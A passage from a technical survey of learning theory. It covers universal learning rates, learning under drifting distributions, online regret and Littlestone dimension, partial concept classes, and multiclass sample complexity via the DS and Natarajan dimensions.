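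A *VCL tree* has one point at the root, two at each node of the next level, then three, and so on. Each node has a branch for every labelling of its points. A class of finite VC dimension d has no infinite VCL tree, because it can't produce all labellings of d + 1 points. If H has no infinite Littlestone tree, its optimal rate is e⁻ⁿ. If it has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, the rate is 1/n. If it has an infinite VCL tree, learning can be arbitrarily slow.

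Hanneke and Moran extended this theory to the agnostic setting in January 2026 and found that the same trees determine the rate. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, had already found the rates for ERM, assuming that it breaks ties in the least favourable way. In the agnostic setting, ERM's rate depends only on whether H and its VC dimension are finite. Here are the rates for some example classes:

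| Class | ERM, L* = 0 | Best learner, L* = 0 | ERM, agnostic | Best learner, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many hypotheses | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ |
| Cutoffs on the natural numbers | 1/n | e⁻ⁿ | o(n^(−1/2)) | e^(−o(n)) |
| Rules that label one natural number 1 | log(n)/n | e⁻ⁿ | o(n^(−1/2)) | e^(−o(n)) |
| Cutoffs on the real line | 1/n | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Non-decreasing rules on pairs of natural numbers | arbitrarily slow | e⁻ⁿ | arbitrarily slow | e^(−o(n)) |
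| All rules on the natural numbers | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

The entry o(n^(−1/2)) means that √n times the excess error tends to zero for every distribution, but no faster rate fixed in advance, such as n^(−0.51), holds for all of them. Similarly, e^(−o(n)) means that learners can achieve any given rate slower than exponential, such as e^(−n/log n), but not e⁻ⁿ itself.

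The class H of non-decreasing rules has infinite VC dimension because, for every m, it shatters the pairs (0, m), (1, m − 1), …, (m, 0), no two of which are comparable. So no sample size works for all distributions, but on each realizable distribution a good learner's error falls exponentially with the sample size.

The finite sets of real numbers fall into the slowest category here, although Antos and Lugosi's learner had an exponential rate. Bousquet and colleagues call a distribution realizable if hypotheses in H can have errors arbitrarily close to zero, so the true set can be infinite, since finite sets can approximate it.

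The third row shows that the logarithmic factor in ERM's error in the realizable setting can appear on a single distribution. The class is an infinite version of the 101-point class with the labels swapped. If all labels are 0, a block of N points with probability p each can keep ERM's error at p until n is about ln(N)/p, when the error is about ln(N)/n. A distribution with infinitely many such blocks, with N growing and p shrinking, produces an error of order log(n)/n at infinitely many sample sizes.

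In the agnostic column, the difference between cutoffs and single numbers disappears for ERM. The rate o(n^(−1/2)) is too coarse to register a logarithm.

### Why noise gives rates just below a familiar one

When a learner compares the best hypothesis with others that disagree with it on a region of probability r, its excess error is of order √(rd/n), apart from a logarithm of 1/r. In a minimax bound, r can stay large as n grows because the distribution can change with n. For a fixed distribution, hypotheses whose error approaches L* also increasingly agree with some best rule, so r tends to zero and the excess error falls faster than 1/√n. How fast r shrinks depends on the distribution, and for some distributions it shrinks arbitrarily slowly.

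An improper learner can use a method whose error converges to the lowest error of any rule, in H or not. If no rule in H comes close to that error, the learner's excess error relative to H eventually becomes negative. The hard distributions for such a learner are therefore those where H contains or approximates the best rule.

For their lower bound, Hanneke and Moran place points x₁, x₂, … along one branch of an infinite Littlestone tree, so that the more likely label at each point determines where the next one lies. Suppose the adversary wants an excess error of order n^(−0.6). The point x_k has probability p_k and a label bias that makes a wrong choice there cost n_k^(−0.6). Two conditions link one scale to the next:

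- n_k is large enough that a bias this small is still hard to detect after n_k examples.
- p_{k+1} is below 1/(4n_k), so the sample probably doesn't contain any later points, which would give away the label of x_k.

The learner then chooses the wrong label at x_k with probability above 1/30, averaged over branches. For some fixed branch, the learner's expected excess error is at least n^(−0.6)/30 for infinitely many n.

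With p₂ = 1/2, the first condition requires n₂ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁷, and the more likely label of x₂ then has probability about 0.50003. The next point, x₃, has probability below 10⁻⁸, and n₃ is about 5 × 10⁴⁶. By 10¹¹ examples, majority vote almost certainly has the right label at x₂, and x₃ and all later points together can add only about 10⁻²⁸ to the excess error. The curve therefore lies far below n^(−0.6) over most of the range between n₂ and n₃.

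The near-exponential rate comes from a similar sequence of scales. Every infinite class has a sequence of labelled points such that, for each i, some hypothesis h_i matches the first i − 1 labels but not the ith. Let the ith point have probability 2^(−i), and flip each label with probability β. By chance, the labels from the ith point onwards can all agree with h_i. A learner that also has to succeed when h_i is right will then usually choose the wrong label at the ith point. This happens with probability at least about β^(4n/2^i). For each i this bound shrinks exponentially in n, but the adversary can use larger i as n grows, so the excess error falls more slowly than e^(−cn) for any fixed c.

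### Worst-case guarantees or individual curves

Bousquet and colleagues argue that minimax bounds are too pessimistic about practice, where the data source is fixed and only the sample size varies. People usually measure a learning curve by training on larger and larger samples from one source. To observe the minimax rate, they would have to repeat this for many sources and keep only the worst error at each sample size. Bousquet and colleagues also cite experiments by David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro from the early 1990s, in which errors fell much faster than the worst-case theory predicts.

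The main weakness of universal rates is that they don't give a sample size. The constants depend on the unknown distribution, and they also absorb the complexity of the class, as Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026) note in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*. A class of ten hypotheses therefore has the same rate, e⁻ⁿ, as a class of ten million.

For a finite class, ERM's failure probability 2|H|e^(−g²n/2) falls to δ once n reaches

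(2/g²) ln(2|H|/δ).

With 1,000 hypotheses, δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.01, this is about 212,000 examples. With a gap of 0.001, it is 21 million. Because g is unknown, we can't tell in advance when the exponential decay will become useful. Replacing g with ε gives the same 1/ε² dependence as the agnostic minimax bound. Someone who must choose a sample size before collecting data, and knows nothing about the distribution, needs a worst-case calculation like this. But for someone who already has a measured curve, the minimax bound is a poor forecast of what more data will do.

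The two criteria can also favour different learners. In classification with a finite class, ERM does well on both, since it has the optimal agnostic rate and an exponential universal rate. Høgsgaard and his co-authors study regression with squared loss and M hypotheses. There, ERM's excess error still falls exponentially on each fixed distribution, but its worst-case excess error is of order √(log(M)/n), while the best learners achieve log(M)/n. Several of those learners average hypotheses and lose the exponential rate because they keep some weight on bad ones. Høgsgaard and his co-authors prove that one averaging method, Q-aggregation, achieves both rates.

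For some countably infinite classes, no learner can have both a worst-case excess error that tends to zero and, on every fixed distribution, an exponentially small probability of excess error. If a learner's worst-case excess error is of order 1/φ(n), there is a fixed distribution on which its probability of having any excess error is at least about e^(−cn/φ(n)) for infinitely many n. With a worst-case guarantee of order 1/√n, this probability can fall no faster than e^(−c√n), and with a guarantee of order 1/n, it doesn't tend to zero.

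## Distributions that change from one example to the next

On a fixed distribution, a learner can always reduce its error by collecting more data. This fails if the source keeps changing, because old examples describe a distribution that no longer exists. For example, the clinic's measuring device might slowly go out of calibration, so that the right cutoff rises slowly from patient to patient. No sample size then brings the excess error down to zero. We can instead ask how fast the source can change while the learner still keeps its excess error below ε.

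### The drift model

Helmbold and Long (1991), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples*, kept the distribution of inputs fixed but let the hypothesis that labels them change after every example, as long as it disagrees with the previous one with probability at most Δ. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, let the joint distribution of inputs and labels change, which also covers noisy labels.

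In this more general model, the examples are independent and example t comes from a distribution P_t. Consecutive distributions P_t and P_{t+1} are at most Δ apart in *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. After t examples, the learner outputs a rule for the next one, and the rule's excess error is measured relative to the best hypothesis under P_{t+1}.

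If the clinic's true boundary moves by 0.001 between two patients, the label probabilities change only for markers in an interval of length 0.001. In that interval, the probability of label 1 drops from 0.9 to 0.1, so Δ is 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008.

When a source drifts in calendar time, Δ also depends on how often examples arrive. If a clinic sees twice as many patients per day, Δ is half as large. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) compare the learner to Rip van Winkle, who sleeps between examples, and ask how long he can sleep without losing track of the changing world.

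### Training on a window

A simple learner runs ERM on the last m examples and ignores the rest. Two things can make a hypothesis's error rate on this window differ from its current error:

- Random fluctuation contributes order √(d/m), by chaining. The examples no longer share one distribution, but the proof still works, since it only needs each example to have the same distribution as its ghost partner.
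- Drift contributes at most iΔ for the example i steps back, which averages to (m + 1)Δ/2 over the window.

ERM's excess error is at most twice the sum of these. Ignoring constants, this is

√(d/m) + mΔ.

The first term falls with m and the second grows. Take d = 10 and a drift of 1/67,500 per example:

| Window m | √(d/m) | mΔ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.001 | 0.318 |
| 500 | 0.141 | 0.007 | 0.149 |
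| 2,250 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.180 |
| 50,000 | 0.014 | 0.741 | 0.755 |

The best window has about 0.63(d/Δ²)^(1/3) examples, and the sum is then about

1.9(dΔ)^(1/3).

This stays below ε only if the drift is at most of order ε³/d. For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, the formula gives a maximum drift of exactly 1/67,500, as in the table. Halving ε divides the tolerable drift by eight, so if the source drifts at a fixed rate over time, the learner has to collect examples eight times as often.

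The argument uses total variation only to limit how much each hypothesis's error can change. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, therefore replace it with the *discrepancy*, the largest change in error over all hypotheses in H, which can be much smaller. For example, if the clinic's patients are now all over 60 but their markers and diagnoses follow the same pattern as before, the total variation distance can be close to 1 even though every cutoff has the same error as before.

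### The logarithm in the tolerable drift

The first bounds came before anyone had applied chaining to this problem. With the union bound, ERM needs about (d/ε²) log(1/ε) examples for an excess error of ε. The source may drift by only about ε during that time, so the tolerable drift comes out as

ε³/(d log(1/ε)).

Helmbold and Long proved a bound of this form in 1991 for targets outside H. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) proved one for joint distributions that drift in total variation. It also showed that no learner can tolerate a drift above order ε³/d, which left a gap of a log(1/ε) factor between the upper and lower bounds. Long closed the gap in 1999 with the simpler proof of the d/ε² sample size described earlier. A window of d/ε² examples is enough, so the tolerable drift is of order ε³/d.

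The logarithm affects the error less than the tolerable drift, because the error depends on the cube root of Δ. A tenfold change in the tolerable drift changes the error by a factor of about 2.2.

### An adversary that keeps moving

The lower bound reuses the hard family of biased coins on a shattered set, where a learner needs order d/ε² examples to find the signs of the biases. Two members of this family with bias c are at most 2c apart in total variation, and c is of order ε. A drift of order ε³/d therefore lets the adversary move to a new member within order d/ε² steps, just as the learner would have enough data about the old one. Ignoring constants, for d = 10 and ε = 0.1 the learner needs 1,000 examples, and a drift of 0.0001 per example changes the distribution by 0.1 over those 1,000 examples.

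The learner also sees examples while the distribution is changing, so we have to check that these examples don't reveal the new signs. Suppose all d coins are fair until r steps before the end. From then on, each coin's bias grows by Δ per step in a hidden direction, so consecutive distributions are exactly Δ apart. The final bias is rΔ, and predicting the wrong label at every point would give an excess error of 2rΔ.

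Most of the labels come from coins that are still nearly fair. Each point receives about r/d of the last r examples, and the squared biases behind its labels add up to about r³Δ²/(3d). The best learner gives later labels more weight, and by the normal approximation it is wrong at a given point with probability of about Φ(−t), where

t = 2√(r³Δ²/(3d)).

Here are the results for d = 10 and Δ = 0.0025:

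| Steps r | Final cost of a wrong label, 2rΔ | Share of points labelled wrongly | Expected excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 47% | 0.047 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 41% | 0.082 |
| 70 | 0.35 | 30% | 0.104 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 18% | 0.090 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 5% | 0.035 |

The adversary faces the reverse of the learner's trade-off. After a short move, the learner can only guess the direction, but a wrong guess adds little error, whereas a long move lets the learner work out the direction. With the best r, the expected excess error is about 0.36(dΔ)^(1/3).

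This matches the upper bound up to a constant. For d = 10, no learner can keep its expected excess error below 0.1 once the drift exceeds about 0.0022. The window formula, with its constants ignored, gave an excess error of at most 0.1 only for drifts up to 0.000015. The two drifts differ by a factor of about 150, but the corresponding errors differ only by a factor of about five.

In 1994 Helmbold and Long wondered whether a learner could do significantly better by gradually reducing the weights of old examples instead of cutting them off. In this model, gradual weighting can help by at most a constant factor, because the lower bound applies to every learner.

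Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, prove a lower bound for any pattern of drift. Let Δ_r be the maximum discrepancy allowed between the current distribution and the distributions in a window of r examples. If the minimum of √(d/r) + Δ_r over r is below 1/3, then for every learner, some allowed sequence of distributions makes its excess error at least 1/275 of that minimum with probability at least 1/8.

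The adversary so far has targeted the error at a single moment. In *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, also from 2023, Mazzetto and Upfal show that the error can stay high on average over an arbitrarily long run. They divide time into blocks that begin and end at the same uniform distribution. In each block the distribution drifts away in a new hidden direction and returns, so data from earlier blocks give no information about the current one. They prove that for estimating a distribution on d points, with Δ below 1/d, the average error is of order (dΔ)^(1/3), and they note that the result also applies to agnostic learning. A single drifting task can therefore stay as hard as the worst case, whereas with a fixed distribution the coins eventually became easy.

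### Targets without noise, or with bounded noise

When some hypothesis labels every example correctly at each moment, a learner needs only about d/ε examples to reach error ε. The source may then drift by about ε over those d/ε steps, so the tolerable drift per step is of order ε²/d. Equivalently, a drift of Δ per step gives an error of order √(dΔ).

Because the target moves, there may be no hypothesis that fits the whole window. But the current target disagrees with only about m²Δ/2 of the last m labels, and Helmbold and Long used the fact that a hypothesis with error above ε is unlikely to make so few mistakes on a long enough window. Their window had (d/ε) log(1/ε) examples, so they could tolerate a drift of ε²/(d log(1/ε)).

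Long removed this logarithm too. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) describes the method as a modification of the one-inclusion graph. It is the rule that allows 15(ρ + d) errors when the best hypothesis makes ρ. The factor of 15 is harmless here because ρ comes only from drift, which the learner has to balance against d anyway.

If the target is fixed and only the input distribution drifts, old labels remain correct. Barve and Long showed that any consistent learner then achieves error ε if the drift is at most of order ε²/(d log(1/ε)).

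For the lower bound with a moving target, Helmbold and Long describe a water truck driving down a dusty road, either spraying or empty with equal probability. We have to predict whether a random point on the road is wet. Everything ahead of the truck is dry, and once we have checked a point behind it, we know whether the truck is spraying. But we are wrong half the time on the first point we check behind it.

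Now put d trucks on d roads of equal length, and let them cover a fraction Δ of the total length per step. After r steps, a random point is behind a truck with probability rΔ. The chance that no earlier point was behind the same truck when we checked it is about e^(−r²Δ/(2d)). The probability of a mistake is therefore at least about

½ · rΔ · e^(−r²Δ/(2d)),

which is 0.3√(dΔ) at r = √(d/Δ). For d = 10, a drift of about 0.011 forces an error of 0.1. The theorem has a weaker constant and requires a drift of 0.055 for the same error. It carries over to half-spaces and axis-parallel boxes, because both can represent the trucks' positions.

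Bounded noise makes the excess error only slightly larger than it is without noise. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, prove that ERM on a suitable window has excess error of order √(dΔ/h), up to logarithmic factors, where h is again the smallest difference between the probabilities of the two labels. They also prove a matching lower bound for half-spaces, provided h³ is above dΔ.

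In all of these cases the tolerable drift is ε divided by the number of examples needed without drift. The last column ignores constants and logarithms and uses d = 10, ε = 0.1 and h = 0.5:

| Labels | Examples without drift | Tolerable drift | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, target in H | d/ε | ε²/d | 0.001 |
| Massart noise, target in H | d/(hε) | hε²/d | 0.0005 |
| Agnostic | d/ε² | ε³/d | 0.0001 |

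These rates assume unlimited computing power. Ma and colleagues construct a polynomial-time learner for half-spaces when every input is at least a margin γ away from the boundary. If every label flips with the same probability, the learner's excess error is of order Δ^(1/3)/γ up to logarithmic factors, the same dependence on the drift Δ as in the agnostic setting. They give evidence that efficient learners can't improve on the exponent 1/3, even with this simple noise. Their evidence is a lower bound for tests based on low-degree polynomials, which extends to all polynomial-time algorithms only under a conjecture.

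### When the drift is unknown

Choosing the best window requires knowing Δ, which a learner usually can't estimate from one example per distribution. A bound on Δ may also be far too pessimistic, because small changes don't have to add up. For example, the labels in two tiny regions could flip back and forth so that consecutive distributions differ by Δ = 0.001, but none differs from the current one by more than 0.001. A window based on Δ gives an error of order Δ^(1/3) = 0.1, although the learner could use far more data and get close to 0.001.

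For noise-free targets, Hanneke, Kanade and Yang give a learner that uses the data to choose its window of recent examples. It extends the window as long as some hypothesis makes only about d log(m/d) mistakes on the last m examples. More mistakes than that show that the target has moved.

In the agnostic setting this test doesn't work, because noise could also cause the mistakes. Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang posed the agnostic case as an open problem in 2019. Mazzetto and Upfal solved it with an algorithm that compares each hypothesis's error rate on the last r examples with its error rate on the last 2r. If the largest difference is at most 4S(r), where S(r) is a bound of order √(d/r) on the random fluctuations, the algorithm doubles r and tests again. Otherwise it stops and runs ERM on the last r examples.

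Both outcomes are informative:

- If the test passes, the true averages over the two windows differ by at most about 5.7S(r). The analysis tracks the quantity 21S(r) plus the drift error, and doubling r lowers 21S(r) by about 6.1S(r), so the sum doesn't increase.
- If it fails, some distribution within the last 2r steps differs from the current one by more than S(r). Every longer window includes that distribution too.

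The resulting excess error is within a constant factor of the guarantee for the best window, apart from a log log r in the confidence term. If the source doesn't drift, the window grows to include at least half of the data.

To find the largest difference, the algorithm flips the labels of the r most recent examples and runs ERM on all 2r examples. This requires that H contain the opposite of each of its hypotheses. A hypothesis that does well on the altered sample errs often on the recent half, as originally labeled, and rarely on the older half.

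The test is slow to detect changes, however. The two windows share half their examples, so the error rates can't differ by more than 1/2. Even if S(r) were just √(d/r), 4S(r) would exceed 1/2 until r reached 64d. With d = 10, the algorithm would always use at least 1,024 examples if it had them, however suddenly the source had changed.

Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use wavelets instead of choosing a window. They treat a hypothesis's errors over time as a noisy signal and estimate the signal's current level. In the simplest version, the wavelet coefficients measure differences between the averages of neighbouring blocks of time, at every scale. The method sets small coefficients to zero, since they may be noise, and shrinks the rest. Its guarantee is similar to that of the doubling window, up to logarithmic factors,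 and it runs ERM once instead of about log n times. A steady trend would force a window to stay short, but other wavelets can represent such a trend with few coefficients.

### No limit on the drift

If Δ can be 1, the adversary can put all of each distribution's weight on a single point and choose its label. If it chooses every label in advance by a coin toss, the learner is wrong half the time, while the best hypothesis for each P_t is always right. A learner can still hope to do nearly as well as the best single hypothesis for the whole sequence. Its *regret* is the number of mistakes it makes over n rounds minus the number made by that hypothesis. This is the setting of *online learning*, where the adversary may also react to earlier rounds.

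The *Littlestone dimension*, Ldim, replaces d and is the depth of the deepest complete Littlestone tree for H. It is at least d, since we can put the points of a shattered set on successive levels, and it can be much larger. Cutoffs have d = 1, but on 1,023 points their Littlestone dimension is 10, because binary search takes ten steps to find one of 1,024 cutoffs. On the real line their Littlestone dimension is infinite, so the adversary can declare every answer the learner gives wrong while some cutoff still fits all the labels.

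When some hypothesis in the class makes no mistakes, the best deterministic learner makes at most Ldim mistakes, where Ldim is the Littlestone dimension of the class. For each example, it predicts the label whose consistent hypotheses have the larger Ldim, so each mistake lowers the Ldim of the remaining hypotheses by at least one.

When every hypothesis makes some mistakes, the adversary can combine the tree with fair coins. It spends n/Ldim rounds at each node of a path, tosses a coin for each label and then follows the branch of the majority. Some hypothesis predicts the majority label at every node, and on k tosses the majority beats a guess by about 0.4√k on average. Adding up the nodes gives an expected regret of at least about

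0.4√(Ldim · n).

Divided by n, this has the same form as the √(d/n) for random examples. In 2009 Shai Ben-David, Dávid Pál and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proved an upper bound with an extra factor of √log n, which is about 3 at n = 10,000. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues removed this factor in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021), so the optimal regret is of order √(Ldim · n). They did so by studying random sampling from a source that can react to the sample drawn so far. Even with such a source, the sample reflects the whole stream for all hypotheses at once if and only if the Littlestone dimension is finite. Thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension, although they are among the easiest classes to learn from independent examples.

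## Classes with undefined points, more labels or real values

All the rates so far are for hypotheses that output 0 or 1 at every input. The clinic might instead want a rule that gives no answer close to the cutoff, chooses among several diagnoses, or predicts a number. With independent examples from one distribution, small changes to the hard families give lower bounds for these rules too. But ERM fails in new ways, and some of the logarithms in the upper bounds remain.

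### Hypotheses that are undefined at some points

A *partial concept* labels each input 0, 1 or ⋆, where ⋆ means undefined and always counts as an error. The standard example is a half-space with a margin, which is undefined within distance γ of its boundary.

A partial class H shatters a set if every 0–1 labelling of the set comes from a concept defined on all of it, and d is again the size of the largest shattered set. A margin can make d much smaller. Half-spaces in 1,000 dimensions have d = 1,001, but if all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, a margin of γ limits d to order 1/γ² in any number of dimensions. For γ = 0.1, this is on the order of 100.

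The lower bounds still hold with the same hard families, because the distribution can put all its weight on a shattered set, where the relevant concepts are defined. In the realizable setting the upper bound also holds, so the rate is still (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

In the agnostic setting, ERM can fail completely. Suppose H contains "always 1" and, for every finite set of points, the concept that labels this set 1 and is undefined elsewhere. No concept assigns the label 0, so d = 0. Let the inputs be uniform on [0, 1], with every label equal to 1. "Always 1" makes no errors, but the concept defined only on the sample points also fits the sample perfectly, and its true error is 1. ERM may pick this concept however large the sample is.

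Replacing every ⋆ with 1 would repair this class, but in general there is no simple way to fill in the undefined points. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, count how many ordinary rules it takes to approximate all concepts in a partial class on n points. Each concept needs a *completion* that disagrees with it on at most a fraction u of the n points, ignoring those where the concept is undefined. They prove that

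(1/u)^(cd log(1/u))

completions are always enough, and that for every small u some partial classes need this many, up to the constant c. An ordinary class of VC dimension D needs only (c/u)^D, by Haussler's packing bound. So any ordinary class that completes all concepts in one of these partial classes must have D of order d log(1/u) or more. Since u can be arbitrarily small, no function of d limits D.

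Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran introduced this theory in 2021 and proved an agnostic upper bound of order

(d log²(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε².

For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the logarithmic factor is about 48. Liang-Yu Zou removed this factor in November 2026 in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*.

Zou starts by measuring how well H fits random labels. A fair coin toss decides the label of each of n points. R is the average of agreements minus disagreements for the concept that fits these labels best, divided by n, where ⋆ counts as a disagreement. For ordinary classes, a small R guarantees that all sample error rates are close to the true ones, but this guarantee fails for partial classes. In the example above, R is zero because the best concept agrees with every 1 and disagrees with every 0, yet a sample error rate can be 0 when the true error is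 1.

A small R is still enough for a different learner, which predicts one hidden label as follows:

- Draw a probability β uniformly between 0 and 1/2, and flip each visible label with probability β.
- Find the smallest number of errors any concept makes on the altered sample, once with the hidden label set to 0 and once with it set to 1.
- Favour the label that gives fewer errors, and average this preference over all the random flips.

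To see why this works, let Φ(β) be the expected minimum number of errors on all n examples when every label flips with probability β. The slope of Φ is the sum, over the examples, of how many more errors the best concept makes if that one label is wrong. But this is exactly how strongly the learner favours the true label when that example is the hidden one. Adding up the slope from 0 to 1/2 gives Φ(1/2) − Φ(0). Here Φ(0) is nL̂, the number of errors the best concept makes on the real sample, and Φ(1/2) is n(1 − R)/2, because the labels are then pure noise. The learner's average loss on hidden labels comes out as exactly

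L̂ + R/2.

The remaining step is to bound R by chaining. Two completions of the same concept can disagree at every point where it is undefined, so the links between successive scales need not be short. Zou therefore replaces the label at each point with a number between −1 and 1. This number is the average label of all the candidates, meaning the concepts that could still be the best one given the completions so far, leaving out those that are undefined at that point. If fewer than a quarter of the candidates are defined there, the number moves only a little and then stays fixed. This can be a poor approximation, but the undefined concepts all count as disagreements, which makes up for it. At scale 2^(−j), the logarithm of the number of links is of order dj³ while their squared lengths shrink like 2^(−j), so the sum over scales converges and R is of order √(d/n).

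The averaging method of Mathiasen and colleagues then turns the hidden-label predictions into a classifier that needs (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, which matches the lower bound. R doesn't depend on L*, so this guarantee doesn't improve when L* is small. Computing one prediction exactly requires going through all 2^(n−1) ways to flip the visible labels. According to the paper, ChatGPT-6 Astra wrote the first draft in mid-October and later used the completions of Alon and colleagues to simplify the proof.

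### More than two labels

With more than two labels, one dimension is no longer enough. Suppose there are two inputs, x and y, three possible diagnoses and six hypotheses:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | h₅ | h₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label of x | A | A | B | B | C | C |
| Label of y | A | B | B | C | C | A |

The *Natarajan dimension* (Nat) is the largest number of points for which we can choose two different labels at each point so that H produces every combination of the chosen labels. Here it is 1. A dimension of 2 would require two labels of x that both occur with the same two labels of y, but any two labels of x have only one label of y in common.

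The *Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension* (DS) uses a weaker condition than Nat. A *pseudo-cube* is a finite set of labellings in which, for every labelling and every point, some other labelling in the set differs from it only at that point. DS is the largest number of points on which H produces a pseudo-cube. The table is a pseudo-cube, since h₁ and h₂ differ only at y, h₂ and h₃ only at x, and so on around to h₆ and h₁, so DS is 2. Nat and DS both equal the VC dimension when there are two labels, but they can be arbitrarily far apart when the number of labels is unlimited. Brukhim and co-authors proved in 2022 that a class is learnable if and only if DS is finite, and built classes with Nat = 1 that are not learnable.

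The DS and Natarajan dimensions each have their own hard family of distributions. In the realizable setting, the family uses the rare points from before, with the true labelling drawn at random from a pseudo-cube. Even if the learner knows the labels of all other points, at least two labels are equally likely at an unseen point, so it errs there at least half the time. This gives a lower bound of order DS/ε. In the agnostic setting, a coin at each point chooses between two labels, and the class must contain a matching hypothesis for every pattern of coins. A pseudo-cube doesn't guarantee this, but a Natarajan-shattered set does, which gives a lower bound of order Nat/ε².

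With many labels, ERM can fail even without noise. Suppose that for each finite set S of points, the class has a hypothesis that labels the points in S with the name of S and all other points 0. If the true label is always 0, ERM may pick the hypothesis for the set of all unseen points, which is wrong on every one of them. No fixed sample size prevents this if the domain is large enough. A learner that answers 0 until it sees another label needs only log(1/δ)/ε examples, because any nonzero label identifies the hypothesis. ERM would also work on this class with a better rule for choosing among the hypotheses that fit the sample, but Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved in 2014 that some learnable classes can't be learned by any proper learner. With two labels, requiring the learner to be proper increases the number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

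#### The realizable rate

The best upper bounds used to be of order DS^1.5/ε, times logarithmic factors. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) removed both the extra √DS and the logarithms by analysing the one-inclusion graph.

With many labels, the algorithm groups together all labellings that agree everywhere except at the hidden point. It predicts the label of one winner per group, so the other labellings in the group lose, meaning that the prediction is wrong for them. In the table, each of the two points has three groups of two, which gives six losses among six labellings, an average of one per labelling. In 2014 Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that this average is at most a constant times DS for every finite set of labellings from H. Pabbaraju proved that it is at most DS. By Hall's theorem, we can then choose the winners so that no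 labelling loses at more than DS points.

Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proves a slightly stronger version. Let G be a finite set of labellings. Li first shows that every function on G is a sum of functions that each depend on at most DS points. We can therefore pick a basis of |G| such functions. For a given point, there are at most as many basis functions that don't depend on it as the point has groups, so at least as many basis functions depend on it as there are losers at it. Since each basis function depends on at most DS points, there are at most DS·|G| losers over all points.

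Combined with a theorem from *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023), this shows that a majority vote among one-inclusion predictors needs only

9.64(DS + log(2/δ))/ε

examples. The constant is unusually small. For DS = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 14,700 examples. With two labels DS equals d, so the same guarantee holds for ordinary classes, where the general guarantees compared earlier require at least 83,000.

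The result also removes a log²n factor from the universal rates for countably many labels, so the three possible realizable rates are the same as for two labels.

Because the number of labels doesn't matter, a label can be a long text. Li considers language models that write out their reasoning one token at a time, and counts an answer as wrong if any token differs from the target. Learning the full text takes at most order (DS + log(1/δ))/ε examples regardless of the text's length, where DS is the DS dimension of the class of next-token rules.

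#### The agnostic rate

For the agnostic setting, it seemed natural to expect DS/ε². Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, showed that the 1/ε² term involves only the Natarajan dimension. With the new realizable bound, their sample size is

(Nat + log(1/δ))/ε² + DS/ε

up to logarithmic factors. Their learner first uses part of the sample to find a short list of candidate labels for every input, which costs DS/ε. It then chooses among the candidates, and with only a few labels left, Nat determines how hard this is.

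Cohen and colleagues require that whenever a hypothesis is right, its label is almost always on the list. It wouldn't be enough for the list to contain the right label often. Suppose that the label is 0 with probability 1/3 and otherwise uniform on 1 to 100, and that each hypothesis predicts one fixed label. The best hypothesis always predicts 0 and is right a third of the time. A list of the labels from 1 to 100 contains the right one two thirds of the time, but a learner that has to choose from this list is right less than 1 percent of the time.

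Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, extended this to every fixed L*. The excess error is of order √(L*·Nat/n) + DS/n, again up to logarithms, so the sample size is about L*·Nat/ε² + DS/ε. Here are the two terms for Nat = 10, DS = 1,000 and L* = 0.1:

| ε | L*·Nat/ε² | DS/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
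| 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

The term for finding the candidate labels is the larger of the two until ε is very small. For the lower bound, Li and colleagues combine noisy coins on a Natarajan-shattered set with a pseudo-cube in a single distribution, so both terms apply to every learner. *Two Dimensions Govern Agnostic Multiclass Transductive Learning* (2026) finds the same two terms when the learner predicts hidden labels in a fixed set of examples.

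The upper bound of Li and colleagues still contains logarithms. Nat is multiplied by log³(en) under the square root, and DS is multiplied by log²(en). At n = 1,000,000 these factors are about 3,250 and 220. The proof that removed the logarithms for two labels assigns a direction to each edge of a cube. Its direct extension to many labels depends on a third dimension, besides Nat and DS, that can be infinite even when DS is finite.

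### Real-valued functions

When the hypotheses are functions with values between 0 and 1, how rich the class H is depends on the scale at which we measure it. The *fat-shattering dimension* at scale γ is the largest k for which there are points x₁, …, x_k and levels r₁, …, r_k such that, for every way to mark the points "high" or "low", some function in H is at least r_i + γ/2 at each high point x_i and at most r_i − γ/2 at each low one.

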